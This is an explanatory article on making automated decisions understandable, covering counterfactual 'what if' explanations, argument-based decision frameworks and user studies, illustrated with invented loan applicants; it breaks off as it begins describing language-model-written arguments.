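# Human-like argument and hypothetical reasoning in automated decisions: do they make decisions easier to follow and check?

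## What does it mean to give automated decisions human forms of reasoning?

An automated decision is one about a person or case that a computer system makes or largely determines. Banks use such systems to refuse loans, doctors to get suggested diagnoses, and officials to get advice. The people affected tend to want reasons, and researchers in explainable AI look for ways to supply them. One proposal in that field is to have machines justify decisions as people do, by weighing arguments for and against and pointing out what would have changed the result.

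Take an invented applicant, Nora, who asks her bank for €20,000. The bank's system uses a simple points formula (real ones are usually more complicated) and refuses any application that scores below 10. Nora scores 4. When she asks why, the bank could answer in at least three ways. It could hand her the list of features and their weights:

| Feature | Nora's application | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
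| Monthly income | €2,400 | +1 per €100 | +24 |
| Time in current job | 6 years | +2 per year | +12 |
| Amount requested | €20,000 | −1 per €1,000 | −20 |
| Late payments, past two years | 2 | −6 each | −12 |
| Total | | | 4 |

The system could give a loan applicant arguments for and against lending to her. Her six years in one job are a reason to lend, because steady work makes repayment likely. But she paid late twice during those years, so the job is weak evidence that she would keep up with a loan this large.

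Or it could give her a "what if": had she asked for €14,000, the bank would have lent it to her.

The system computes the list. The argument and the "what if" are the human forms of reasoning, closer to what a clerk might tell her in person.

### Following a decision and checking it

Comprehensibility is how well a person can follow why a decision came out as it did. Byrne (2023), in *Good Explanations in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describes how people overrate their understanding of a system and notice the gaps only when they have to explain how it works. So if Nora nods at the argument, that is little evidence that she understands it until she can put the reason in her own words or use it.

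Nora might use an explanation to predict the system's decisions on new or changed cases. How well an explanation lets someone do this is called its simulatability, and the list of weights does best. Nora can work out from the list that a request for €15,000 would score 9 and fail. She learns from the "what if" what would happen at €14,000, but she would have to guess about €16,000 or whether waiting a year would help. She learns from the argument whether each fact counts for or against the request, but not how much.

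An explanation is faithful if the reasons in it are the ones that produced the decision. The argument about Nora's job is not faithful, though it sounds sensible. It treats the late payments as grounds for discounting her steady work, but the formula subtracts 12 points for two late payments however long the applicant has held a job. The "what if" is faithful about the one case it describes, since a request for €14,000 would have scored 10.

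Checking means finding out whether a decision, or a step towards it, is right. Suppose the second late payment is the bank's mistake, because Nora paid on time and the bank booked the money to the wrong account. She can catch the error from her bank statement without understanding the formula, and once the bank corrects it, she scores exactly 10 and gets the loan. A loan officer who knows the formula can calculate her score as 4, confirm that it is below 10, and still miss the error. If the statement is in the file and the officer signs the refusal anyway because the system recommended it, that is overreliance, which means following the system's advice when it is wrong.

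The gap between following an argument and checking it can be much wider than this. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's language model (an AI system trained on text to produce text). *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he published only code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument, and no ordinary paper in English. The code ran to 17 million lines. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independently written checking programs had accepted it. Nobody has read the proof through, and *After the heroes*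 (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

People had to understand only the statement of the theorem. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted those few lines, and two separate tools confirmed that the 17 million lines prove exactly that statement. A machine could check the rest because a formal proof, as Hales (2026) defines it in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, is one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

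Nora's refusal is much harder to check. A program can check the sum in the table, and a clerk can check the payment records. But nobody can write down in a few exact lines what would make it right to refuse her, and no agreed rules lead from her file to the answer. Whether six points per late payment is fair, or whether €20,000 is too much for someone on her wage, is a matter of judgment. Checking those judgments must rely at least partly on reasons a person can follow, so the form of the reasons matters more for loans than it did for the Riemann hypothesis.

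### Why researchers proposed human forms

The case for human forms of reasoning began with *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), which argued that most work on explainable AI relied on researchers' intuitions about what makes a good explanation, and that the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a layperson. Miller thought researchers should start from how people explain things to each other, so he surveyed more than 250 social science publications on the subject.

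Miller argues that explanations are contrastive, which he considers perhaps the most important point. When people ask why something happened, they almost always want to know why it happened instead of something else, usually something they had expected, and they often leave that alternative unstated. Miller follows the philosopher Peter Lipton in calling the event that happened the "fact" and the alternative the "foil".

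The answer depends heavily on the foil. Nora's "why did you refuse me?" might mean "when you lent to my colleague, whose record is identical to mine". If the colleague asked for only €12,000, the amount alone explains the difference, because the two applications have the same income, job and late payments. Or she might mean "when you lent me the same sum two years ago". Her income was the same then, but she had never paid late, so the late payments explain the difference. Either way, the bank needs to explain only the difference between two cases. Lipton argues, and Miller agrees, that this makes a contrastive question easier to answer than a plain one, because explaining why the bank refused Nora "rather than not refusing her" would require listing every cause.

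Miller admits that while people can usually guess from tone and context which foil another person has in mind, a machine has to ask for it or infer it. If the machine picks the wrong foil, its answer will be true but won't help the person who asked.

Miller also concluded from this literature that people expect an explanation to give one or two causes out of a great many, and that they select those causes in a biased way. Statistics alone don't satisfy them, so "applicants with your score often default" is a poor answer unless it comes with a cause. Explanation is also social, part of a conversation in which the speaker takes account of what the listener already believes. A table of weights does badly by all of these standards because it lists every factor without selecting among them and is the same for everyone who asks.

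Byrne (2019), in *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, approached the matter through the psychology of imagination. People explain events partly by imagining alternatives to them, by thinking about how things could have gone. Byrne argued that such thoughts could make the decisions of an inscrutable system intelligible to its developers and users. From this comes the counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to be different for the system to decide otherwise. (It is easy to mix this up with the foil. Nora's foil is the outcome she wanted, a loan. The counterfactual is the changed application that would have led to it.)

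Byrne added that some counterfactuals help people more than others, and that the ones people create themselves are a guide to which will help. Nora was six points short. She could have made them up by asking for €6,000 less, earning €600 more a month, staying three more years in her job, or having one fewer late payment. All four statements are equally true, and the formula gives no reason to prefer one over another, so some such guide is necessary. According to Miller, the things that make it easier for people to imagine an event happening differently include how abnormal it was and how much control the person had over it. By that standard, the amount Nora asked for is a natural choice, since she could have asked for less.

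The same fact can also be put in an ordinary causal sentence. Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, compare the two forms using a refused loan. The counterfactual explanation is that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had asked for less, and the causal one is that the bank refused because the applicant asked for a lot. With the causal explanation, Nora has to work out the alternative herself. Celar and Byrne also remark that few studies had examined how people understand such counterfactuals about other people's decisions, although many systems already relied on them. The whole proposal started as an inference from how people explain things to one another, and it is a further step to suppose that the same sentences work when a formula, or something far more complex, makes the decision.

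Arguing for and against a decision has a related but separate history. Dietz, Kakas and Michael (2022), in *Argumentation*, want it to be the logical foundation of AI that works alongside people. They draw on the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who concluded that people use arguments to reach conclusions and justify claims. Their more technical reason is that new information can overturn a conclusion in everyday reasoning, whereas in classical logic a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added. For example, "She paid late twice, so refuse her" was a fair inference until Nora's bank statement turned up. Argumentation allows for this because a new argument can defeat an old one, and computer scientists can represent such conflicts as a graph and compute which arguments survive.

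Dietz and colleagues also expect these machines to settle for acceptable answers where no best one exists, and to make up for this by explaining the alternatives. That seems right for a case like Nora's, where two sensible loan officers might disagree and a score of 4 looks more final than the judgment behind it.

Giving automated decisions human forms of reasoning risks making their explanations unfaithful to how the decisions were made. People often justify a choice with reasons that make it look good, which may not be the reasons they made it. Miller distinguishes justification, which shows why a decision is good, from explanation, which concerns the process that led to it. Yet he also allows that a less likely but more convincing account may sometimes be better if the aim is to win people's trust or get them to act in some positive way. He notes that the explainer and the listener then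 want different things. It is hard to see what Nora would gain from such an account, which would persuade her without helping her find the bank's mistake.

### Borrowing the form and borrowing the habits

People find arguments and "what ifs" familiar because they use them all the time. But psychologists have also found many cognitive biases in human reasoning, in which something irrelevant systematically influences judgment.

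A human loan officer judging Nora's application in place of the formula could be biased in several ways. If she has just closed a file in which someone put the risk of default at 40 percent, she may guess a higher risk for Nora than she otherwise would. Psychologists call this pull of an irrelevant number anchoring. Wording could also sway her, which is called framing. "Nine in ten borrowers like Nora repay" sounds safer than "one in ten defaults", though the two mean the same. And if she disliked Nora from the start, she may study the late payments closely and skim the six years of steady work. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and credit whatever fits what one already thinks.

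Advocates of more human-like machines know that human reasoning is flawed. Dietz and colleagues grant that people's decisions follow a heavily biased form of reasoning, but defend the shortcuts as necessary for creatures with limited memory and time. Miller goes further and argues that the biases people bring to explanation can improve their interactions with explanatory AI. In their survey *(Ir)rationality in AI*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) ask whether people can accept that machines designed to be more human-like will sometimes mimic human irrationality.

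An automated system can have the form of human justification, meaning reasons for and against, contrasts and "what ifs", without the habits of human judgment, meaning the shortcuts and biases that determine which way a decision goes. The bank's formula with a "what if" attached is like this, because it adds up the same four numbers no matter which file came before. A system that learned from twenty years of loan officers' decisions and prints only the word "refused" has none of the form, but it may have picked up the officers' habits, even if nobody at the bank intended it to. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi point out that systems that learn statistically take in human biases with their data, whereas in systems built from explicit rules the bias tends to enter through the rules that people wrote.

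Automated decisions can, in principle, come with reasons that people can follow and still be free of human bias. But the form of human reasoning is sometimes hard to separate from its habits in practice.

Some human habits of reasoning make a decision easier to follow. A person short of time may count the reasons on each side and ignore their weights, a shortcut called tallying. Nora's file has two features in favour and two against, and anyone can check that count in their head. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi report that some researchers think building heuristics like this into a machine's decision procedure would make its decisions easier to explain. However, tallying counts a €20,000 request and a €200,000 request equally, as one reason against.

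Selection is the harder case. Human forms of reasoning give one or two causes instead of the full table, which is much of what makes them easy to follow, but something has to determine which causes to give. Nora's four "what ifs" are equally faithful to the formula. If the bank gives her the one about the amount, she will probably apply for less. If it tells her that she would have got the loan with one fewer late payment, she has a reason to check her payment record, where the mistake is.

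Finally, the people who read the reasons can be biased. Even when an unbiased machine produces a balanced argument, an officer who leans towards refusal may accept only the parts that support it.

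## Do "what if" explanations help people understand a decision?

A clerk could find Nora's four "what ifs" by hand, because her bank's formula only adds up points. Other systems are much harder to read. A neural network, for example, learns its own rule from past cases and stores it as numerical weights, and people can rarely tell from the weights why it gave a particular answer. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed instead searching through changed versions of an application for one that gets the other answer. They tried this on a small network that predicts law students' grades from three facts about each student, and they did not need to explain any of its 941 weights.

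They wanted a counterfactual to help a person understand why a system made its decision, give her grounds for challenging it, and show her what to change next time. They argued that she doesn't need to know the system's internal logic for any of this. Other researchers have since tested the claim about understanding the most.

### The nearest application that would pass

The search looks for the application closest to the real one that yields the other decision, so a lot depends on what "closest" means.

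Tomas, another invented applicant, asks for a loan from a bank that considers only income and debt. His score is 2 × income − 3 × debt, with both in units of €10,000, and the bank lends at 4 or more. Tomas earns €40,000 and owes €20,000, so he scores 2 × 4 − 3 × 2 = 2 and the bank refuses. With an income of €50,000, he would have scored 2 × 5 − 3 × 2 = 4. With debts of €13,333, he would have scored 2 × 4 − 3 × 1.33, which is also 4. Both "what ifs" are true, but Tomas would act on the first by seeking a €10,000 raise and on the second by paying off €6,667 of debt.

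In units of €10,000, the income has to move by 1 and the debt by only 0.67, so the debt explanation is closer. But €10,000 may be a small step for incomes, which vary a lot, and a big one for debts. Wachter and colleagues therefore divide each change by the typical spread of that fact among applicants. If the spread is 2 for income and 1 for debt, the income explanation becomes the closer one:

| Changed application | Score | Distance, unscaled | Distance, scaled |
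|---|---|---|---|
| Income €50,000, debts €20,000 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Income €40,000, debts €13,333 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Income €45,000, debts €16,667 | 4 | 0.83 | 0.58 |

Their measure of spread is the median absolute deviation (MAD). Suppose five past applicants earned €10,000, €20,000, €40,000, €60,000 and €200,000. The middle income is €40,000. The gaps between it and the five incomes are, in order of size, €0, €20,000, €20,000, €30,000 and €160,000, and the middle gap is €20,000, or 2 units. The one very rich applicant has no effect on the result, which is why Wachter and colleagues prefer this measure to the more usual standard deviation. The scaled distance is then

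$$d(x_i,x')=\sum_{k\in F}\frac{|x_{i,k}-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

Here $x_i$ is the real application and $x'$ is a changed one. $F$ is the set of facts the system uses, $k$ is any one of them, and $x_{i,k}$ and $x'_k$ are its values in the two applications. The formula divides the size of each change by the spread of that fact and adds up the results.

The search itself has to balance getting the other answer against staying close to the real application:

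$$\min_{x'}\;\max_{\lambda}\;\Big[\,d(x_i,x')+\lambda\,\big(y'-f_w(x')\big)^2\Big]$$

The term $f_w(x')$ is the score the system gives the changed application, where $w$ stands for the system's weights, and $y'$ is the score we want, which is 4 for Tomas. The squared term is a penalty for missing that target. "Min" means choosing the $x'$ that makes the expression in brackets smallest. "Max" applies to $\lambda$ (lambda), which sets how heavily a miss counts. In practice, a programmer keeps raising $\lambda$ until the score is close enough to the target. With the scaled distance and $\lambda$ at 0.1, the best compromise for Tomas is an income of €43,750, which scores 2.75. With $\lambda$ at 1, the income is €49,375, which scores 3.88, and with $\lambda$ at 10, it is within €70 of the full €50,000.

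This is much like training a network, except that training adjusts the weights to fit the data, whereas here the weights stay fixed and the application changes. The same standard software can do both.

This distance also tends to leave most facts unchanged because it adds up the changes without squaring them. If Wachter and colleagues had squared each unscaled change before adding, the nearest passing application for Tomas would have an income of €43,077 and debts of €15,385. He would then have to change both, and if the application had twenty facts, he might have to change all of them.

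The choice of distance drastically changed the explanations for the law students. The network predicted above-average results for one student, who had a grade average of 3.7 and an entrance exam score of 48. Wachter and colleagues asked what would have to differ for the prediction to be average. When they used unscaled, squared changes, the answer included a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible. When they asked the same question about the same student and network using the scaled distance, the grade average stayed at 3.7 and the exam score fell to 32.4.

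For two black students, the counterfactual included being white, which showed that the network's predictions for them depended on race. But race may still have affected someone's score even if it does not appear in their counterfactual, because a counterfactual describes only some of the facts that the decision depends on. Similarly, Tomas could read that a higher income would have got him the loan and never learn that his debts count against him.

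Another problem is that the search treats every fact as if it could change by itself. Nora could have passed with €600 more a month. But if she takes a new job to earn it, she loses the 12 points for her six years in the old one, and her score drops to −2. Wachter and colleagues knew they were ignoring such connections. They defend this partly by saying that people can use counterfactuals to look for errors in their data, and errors do occur one entry at a time. That defence fits Nora's wrongly booked payment well, but it is little help to someone who follows the advice and changes jobs.

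Because many counterfactuals can be true of the same decision, they suggest giving people several different ones. This would work very well for Tomas. If he knew that the bank's rule was a simple weighted sum, he could use his two "what ifs" to work out that €10,000 of income makes up for €6,667 of debt, and then to predict every decision the bank could make. He could learn far less from a handful of counterfactuals if the rule were nonlinear and used ten facts.

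### What people learn from them

Byrne (2026) writes in *Imaginative Thought* that programmers can choose from several hundred algorithms for generating counterfactuals. Tests on people are much rarer. Celar and Byrne cite a review of almost 120 papers on the subject, fewer than a fifth of which tested how users understood the explanations.

*Rules or Weights?* (2026) describes two ways to test whether people understand a system's decisions. In forward simulation, a person sees an application and predicts what the system will decide. In counterfactual simulation, the person changes a fact in the application to get a different decision. A "what if" explanation gives away one answer to the counterfactual task, so the harder test is whether it helps people with forward simulation on new cases.

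A "what if" explanation might not help someone understand a decision. Suppose Tomas concludes from his explanation that the bank wants an income of €50,000. He would then expect it to accept someone who earns €60,000 and owes €30,000, but that person scores 3 and is refused. He would also expect it to refuse someone who earns €30,000 and owes €5,000, but that person scores 4.5 and is accepted.

Celar and Byrne ran four online experiments, each with 173 to 186 people. Everyone began with 16 cases in which an app made a decision and explained it. For some people, the app decided whether a drinker was over the legal limit for driving, using facts such as weight and units of alcohol. For others, it decided whether a chemical was safe to handle, using technical values that meant little to them. Both versions used the same underlying numbers. Half the people read counterfactual explanations (she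 would have been over the limit if she had drunk more) and half read causal ones (she was under the limit because she drank little). Everyone rated how helpful each explanation was, then judged 16 new cases without seeing the app's decision or any explanation.

In the first experiment, participants had to predict the app's decisions. They rated the counterfactuals as more helpful than the causal explanations, but predicted no better with them. Average accuracy was low, at 66 percent for alcohol and 56 percent for chemicals, where guessing would give 50 percent. Celar and Byrne had made the task hard by choosing cases close to the limit. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either type helped.

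The second experiment asked people to imagine that the new cases were about themselves and to decide whether they would drive or handle the chemical. This time the counterfactual group's decisions agreed more often with the app's, which were always right. The advantage was small and uneven, with counterfactuals doing better on eight of the 16 cases and worse on six. Counterfactuals helped when the person was under the limit or the chemical was safe to handle, whereas causal explanations helped when the person was over the limit or the chemical was unsafe.

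Celar and Byrne suggest that people take more notice of whichever explanation mentions the danger. In a safe case that is the counterfactual, "she would have been over the limit if", and in a dangerous case it is the causal explanation, "she was over the limit because". The experiments did not test loans, but a refusal is also bad news. If the same pattern holds, Tomas would learn more from "because you owe a lot" than from "if you had owed less", even though researchers usually illustrate counterfactuals with refusals like his.

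In the last two experiments, Celar and Byrne reversed every decision the app made, along with its explanation. For example, the app might say someone was over the limit because she had drunk too little. The wording of the explanations no longer affected ratings or accuracy, but familiarity with the topic did. With alcohol, people found the explanations unhelpful and relied on what they already knew. Their predictions matched the app's decisions only 42 percent of the time, and their own decisions matched 43 percent of the time. With chemicals, the figures were 52 and 53 percent, about what guessing would give.

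Whether the alcohol result is good depends on what the explanations are for. People who disagreed with this app were right, so they checked its decisions fairly well. But people were bad at predicting those decisions, since they had seen 16 wrong ones in a row and still expected sensible ones. The people who judged chemicals had nothing to check the app against. Most loan applicants are probably closer to the chemicals group, as they know their own records but not what makes a borrower risky.

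In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 236 people to four groups and had them estimate the prices of Dutch houses with an AI's help. One group got no explanation, and another got scores for how much each feature of the house contributed to the AI's price. A third got an ordinary counterfactual, which described changes to the house that would have lowered the AI's price by 50,000 and gave one exact value for each changed feature. The fourth got a counterfactual with ranges of values instead. For Tomas, this might be "the bank would have lent to you with any income from €50,000 to €55,000 and any debts from €15,000 to €20,000".

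For the first 20 houses, people saw the AI's price and the explanation and then estimated the true price. Only those shown ranges came significantly closer to the true price than the group without explanations. For the next 20 houses, they estimated the AI's price without seeing it, and no type of explanation made them better at this. Finally, they chose for each of 30 houses whether to leave the estimate to the AI. People who had seen ranges left it to the AI more often than the group without explanations, but only when they had full information about the house.

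Röber and colleagues call ranges clearly superior, which is more than their results support. Ranges did better than no explanation and single counterfactuals narrowly failed to, but the types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another. The extra reliance is also hard to judge. People generally made larger errors on their own than when they followed the AI, so leaving the estimate to it was often sensible. But Röber and colleagues did not vary the AI's accuracy, so they could not tell whether ranges would also lead people to follow an inaccurate one.

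In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to accept or reject loan applications. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some also got one of four kinds of explanation. The counterfactual group saw three changed versions of each application. They rated their explanations as harder to understand than another group rated explanations that listed each fact's contribution. Cau and Spano did not test whether the counterfactual group actually understood less.

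Participants' decisions were more accurate with counterfactuals, though the improvement did not meet the strict threshold that Cau and Spano had set for significance. Cau and Spano also interpreted a follow-up analysis as showing that counterfactuals encouraged people to follow the AI when it was right. But they found that the gain in accuracy shrank on those loans. The two findings are hard to reconcile, because following correct advice is the same as deciding correctly. The results are more consistent if counterfactuals mainly helped people reject wrong advice and changed little when the advice was right. That would be the more valuable effect, but the evidence for it comes from three loans per person and an analysis that Cau and Spano had not planned in advance.

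Counterfactuals can also change people's choices when there is no right answer. Byrne describes experiments with a well-known puzzle in which people choose between two programmes to fight a disease that threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, so each saves 200 on average. When an AI recommended the opposite of what people had chosen, only a fifth to a quarter of them switched. When it added that past outcomes would have been worse under their choice, between a third and nearly a half switched. A matching causal explanation had no such effect. So when people agree more with a system after reading a counterfactual, as in Celar and Byrne's second experiment, it may be partly because the counterfactual persuaded them.

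### Which counterfactuals people want

When a search finds many true counterfactuals, the system's designers need a way to choose among them. They mostly use computable measures, such as how close the changed application is to the real one (proximity) and how few facts differ (sparsity). Several research groups have checked whether these measures match people's preferences.

Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, began with a pilot in which 20 people read about refused loans. For each loan, they chose between two sets of changes that would have reversed the decision. They chose the set with better proximity, meaning the one closer to the original application, in 63.81 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The set they chose less often did better on a version of proximity that counts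 some changes as harder than others, using difficulties set by the researchers. Participants disagreed about which changes are hard. One would rather have moved from a private employer to a government job than borrowed less.

In their main study, with 41 people, Choudhury and colleagues used 25 choices to work out how hard each person found different changes. They then offered new pairs, in which one option was closer by the ordinary measure and the other was closer for that person. People chose the personal option 80.2 percent of the time. For Tomas, the scaled distance is 0.50 for the income explanation and 0.67 for the debt explanation, so the income explanation is closer by that measure. But if he finds a step in income more than a third harder than a step in debt, the debt explanation is better for him.

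People also had limits. One person said they could not realistically raise their income by more than 20 percent without a new job, and Tomas would need 25 percent. Choudhury and colleagues combined limits and personal difficulties into a simple model, in which people first rule out anything beyond their limits and then take the easiest option left. The model predicted 27 of 32 choices, but it was built from the same people's answers, so it will probably do worse on other people.

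Loans may be a special case, as applicants obviously want easy ways to qualify. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, and compared the ratings with seven standard measures. Across all 85, only one measure correlated significantly with overall quality, at a modest 0.31. That measure reflects whether the changed case is closer to real cases with the new answer than to cases with any other answer. People seemed to prefer fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive ones for obesity, while heart disease showed no clear pattern. Combining the measures hardly helped. With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per topic, the study could detect only strong relationships, but a measure meant to stand in for human judgment should correlate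 strongly with it.

People do seem to value advice that they could follow and that they believe would work. Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, analysed ratings of 30 counterfactuals by 206 people. Those two qualities, which they call feasibility and trust, were the best predictors of satisfaction with an explanation. More complex explanations were not necessarily less satisfying, which casts some doubt on the common assumption that the smallest change makes the best explanation.

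However, people's satisfaction with an explanation is a poor guide to whether it helps them check a decision. Nora cannot go back and pay a bill on time, so a system that offered only changes she could still make would leave out the one "what if" that points towards her bank's mistake.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in what people were asked to predict. Byrne's review concludes that counterfactuals help people predict an AI's decisions compared with no explanation, and that causal explanations help just as much. Röber and colleagues found no such benefit when people predicted house prices. For a yes-or-no decision, a counterfactual shows people a point near where the answer changes, which helps them predict other decisions. A house price has no such boundary, so Röber and colleagues had to pick an arbitrary target, 50,000 below the AI's price.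 Knowing how to reach that target is little help in predicting the AI's price for the next house.

The tie between counterfactual and causal explanations is less surprising given what they contained. When people come up with their own, they put different facts in each. Byrne describes a story in which someone picks one of two sealed envelopes, finds a hard multiplication inside, and fails to solve it in her head in 30 seconds. Asked to complete "it wouldn't have happened if", people tended to mention the choice of envelope, which was under her control. Asked to complete "it happened because", they mentioned the time limit or the lack of pen and paper as often as the choice of envelope. Celar and Byrne deliberately removed this difference, so that both wordings named the same fact about the same case. Neither wording gave numbers. The counterfactuals described amounts with words like "more"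 and "fewer", and the causal explanations used words like "many" and "few". A reader of either could learn which way a fact counts but not how much, and cases close to the limit depend on the amount.

Psychologists also have a theory about the wording itself. According to the dual-possibility theory, people who hear a causal statement at first imagine only what happened, while people who hear a counterfactual imagine both what happened and what might have happened instead. Eye movements provide good evidence for this. In one experiment that Byrne describes, people looked at pictures while they listened to a story about a flower shop. When they heard that if there had been roses there would have been lilies, they looked at a picture of roses and lilies and then, within a few hundred milliseconds, at the same picture crossed out. They went on glancing between the two. People who heard "if there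 are roses then there are lilies" mostly looked only at the picture that was not crossed out.

A person who has two situations in mind can compare them and see what made the difference. But she also has to remember both, keep track of which one is real, and switch her attention between them. This effort could explain why people find counterfactuals helpful but don't always do better with them. It might also explain the low ratings in Cau and Spano's study, where people had to compare each application, which had eleven facts, with three alternatives.

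These studies don't test the theory very hard, though. Celar and Byrne explain the better decisions in their second experiment by saying that the extra information outweighed the extra effort, but they could have explained a bad result just as easily by saying that it didn't. If effort mattered a lot, counterfactuals should have helped less with the unfamiliar chemicals, where the alternative is harder to imagine, but they didn't. Cau and Spano's participants even reported less effort with counterfactuals when the AI was right. A better test would give everyone the same facts and numbers and vary only how many alternatives they had to keep in mind.

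## How can a system decide by weighing arguments?

A "what if" shows Tomas how he could have got a different answer, but not the arguments for and against the answer he got. Some systems set out those arguments first and compute the decision from them. Most of these systems build on Dung (1995), *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. Dung wanted to study how people argue and find ways to do the same on a computer.

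### Which arguments survive

Dung's framework consists of a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. What the arguments say plays no part in the calculation. For Nora's application there might be three:

- A: Nora has held one job for six years, so the bank should lend to her.
- B: She paid late twice in that time, so her steady job is weak evidence.
- C: The bank booked one of those payments to the wrong account, so she did not pay late twice.

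Argument C attacks argument B, and B attacks argument A. Nothing attacks C, so the system accepts C and rejects B. Since B was the only argument attacking A, the system also accepts A. Researchers call this reinstatement, because C restores A, which B had defeated.

In Dung's terms, an argument is acceptable with respect to a set of arguments if the set attacks everything that attacks the argument. A set is admissible if its members don't attack one another and each of them is acceptable with respect to the set. The set {A} is not admissible, because nothing in it attacks B, but {A, C} is.

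A program can find the arguments that even a cautious reasoner should accept by starting with the empty set and repeatedly applying one function:

$$F(S)=\{x : S \text{ attacks every attacker of } x\}$$

For Nora, F(∅) is {C}, because only C has no attackers. F({C}) is {A, C}, because C attacks B, which attacks A. Applying F again changes nothing, so the program stops. Before the bank statement turned up, there was no C, and the same procedure would have accepted B and rejected A.

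Zhong, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *An Explainable Multi-Attribute Decision Model based on Argumentation*, turn such calculations into readable text. Their program arranges the arguments as a dispute, in which an opponent raises every possible attack on what a proponent says and the proponent needs one answer to each. It then uses templates to write the dispute out in sentences. Nora's dispute would have three lines, A, B and C, with the proponent speaking last.

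The framework doesn't always produce an answer. Suppose the bank adds an argument D, that its own records show the payment arrived late. C and D now attack each other, so every argument has an attacker and the cautious procedure accepts none. A less cautious system could accept either {A, C} or {B, D}, since both are admissible. The system's designer decides whether Nora or the bank gets the benefit of the doubt.

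*Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity* (2025) gives an example of a similar deadlock, with three loan models in place of arguments. Two models would refuse an applicant and one would accept, and each model attacks those that disagree with it. The attacks alone can't decide the outcome, even though two of the three models would refuse.

### Adding support and strength

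Attack graphs also don't account for how strong an objection is. Even a slight one defeats an argument if it goes unanswered, whereas a loan decision usually depends on the balance of stronger and weaker reasons.

Researchers therefore extended the graphs in two ways. Arguments can support each other as well as attack each other, and each one starts with a base score between 0 and 1 for how strong it is by itself. Such a graph is called a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework. A fixed rule then calculates each argument's final strength from its base score and the arguments that attack or support it.

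Most of the systems described below use a rule called DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate). Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, break rules of this kind into two steps. The first combines an argument's attackers into one number, $v_a$, and its supporters into another, $v_s$:

$$v_a=1-\prod_i(1-a_i)\qquad v_s=1-\prod_j(1-s_j)$$

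Here the $a_i$ are the final strengths of the attackers and the $s_j$ those of the supporters. If there is only one attacker, $v_a$ equals its strength, and if there are none, $v_a$ is 0. Two attackers of strength 0.6 and 0.5 combine to 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, so more attackers can raise the total but never above 1.

The next step moves the base score, $v_0$, down towards 0 if the attackers are stronger and up towards 1 if the supporters are:

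$$\text{strength}=\begin{cases}v_0-v_0\,(v_a-v_s) & \text{if } v_a\ge v_s\\[2pt] v_0+(1-v_0)\,(v_s-v_a) & \text{if } v_s>v_a\end{cases}$$

Suppose Tomas takes his application to a second bank, which uses this rule and lends if "grant the loan" ends with a score above 0.5. "Grant the loan" starts at 0.5. "He has a steady income", which scores 0.8, supports it, and "he has high debt", which scores 0.6, attacks it. The final score is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.6, so the bank lends.

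Then a clerk adds the objection "his contract ends in two months" against the income argument, with a score of 0.5. The income argument falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. It is now weaker than the debt argument, so "grant" ends at 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4 and the bank refuses.

| Argument | Base score | Strength before the objection | Strength after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| His contract ends in two months (attacks income) | 0.5 | not yet raised | 0.5 |
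| He has a steady income (supports granting) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| He has high debt (attacks granting) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Grant the loan | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Tomas can also get "what ifs" from this graph. If the objection had scored less than 0.25, the income argument would have stayed above 0.6 and he would have got the loan. Yin and colleagues distinguish between changing a base score, which means believing an argument more or less, and changing the weight of a link, which means treating the argument as more or less relevant. For example, Tomas might admit that his contract ends in two months but say this hardly matters because his employer renews it every year. Yin and colleagues' method measures how sensitive the result is to each link's weight and adjusts the weights step by step until the graph gives the desired result.

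The numbers make the graph look more exact than it is. If the model or person writing the arguments had listed Tomas's debt twice in different words, at 0.6 each time, the two attacks would have combined to 0.84, and the bank would have refused him even before anyone mentioned his contract.

The choice of rule can also change the decision. Yin and colleagues describe quadratic energy, a rule that adds up the supporters, subtracts the attackers, and reduces the effect of small differences. With the same arguments and base scores, "grant" ends at 0.519 without the objection and at 0.5008 with it, so the bank lends either way. Tomas's file doesn't show which rule is right for him.

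### Letting a language model write the arguments

People long had to prepare the arguments for such systems by hand, which restricted their use. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, had a language model do it instead. They tested this on judging whether claims are true, and the system works in three steps:

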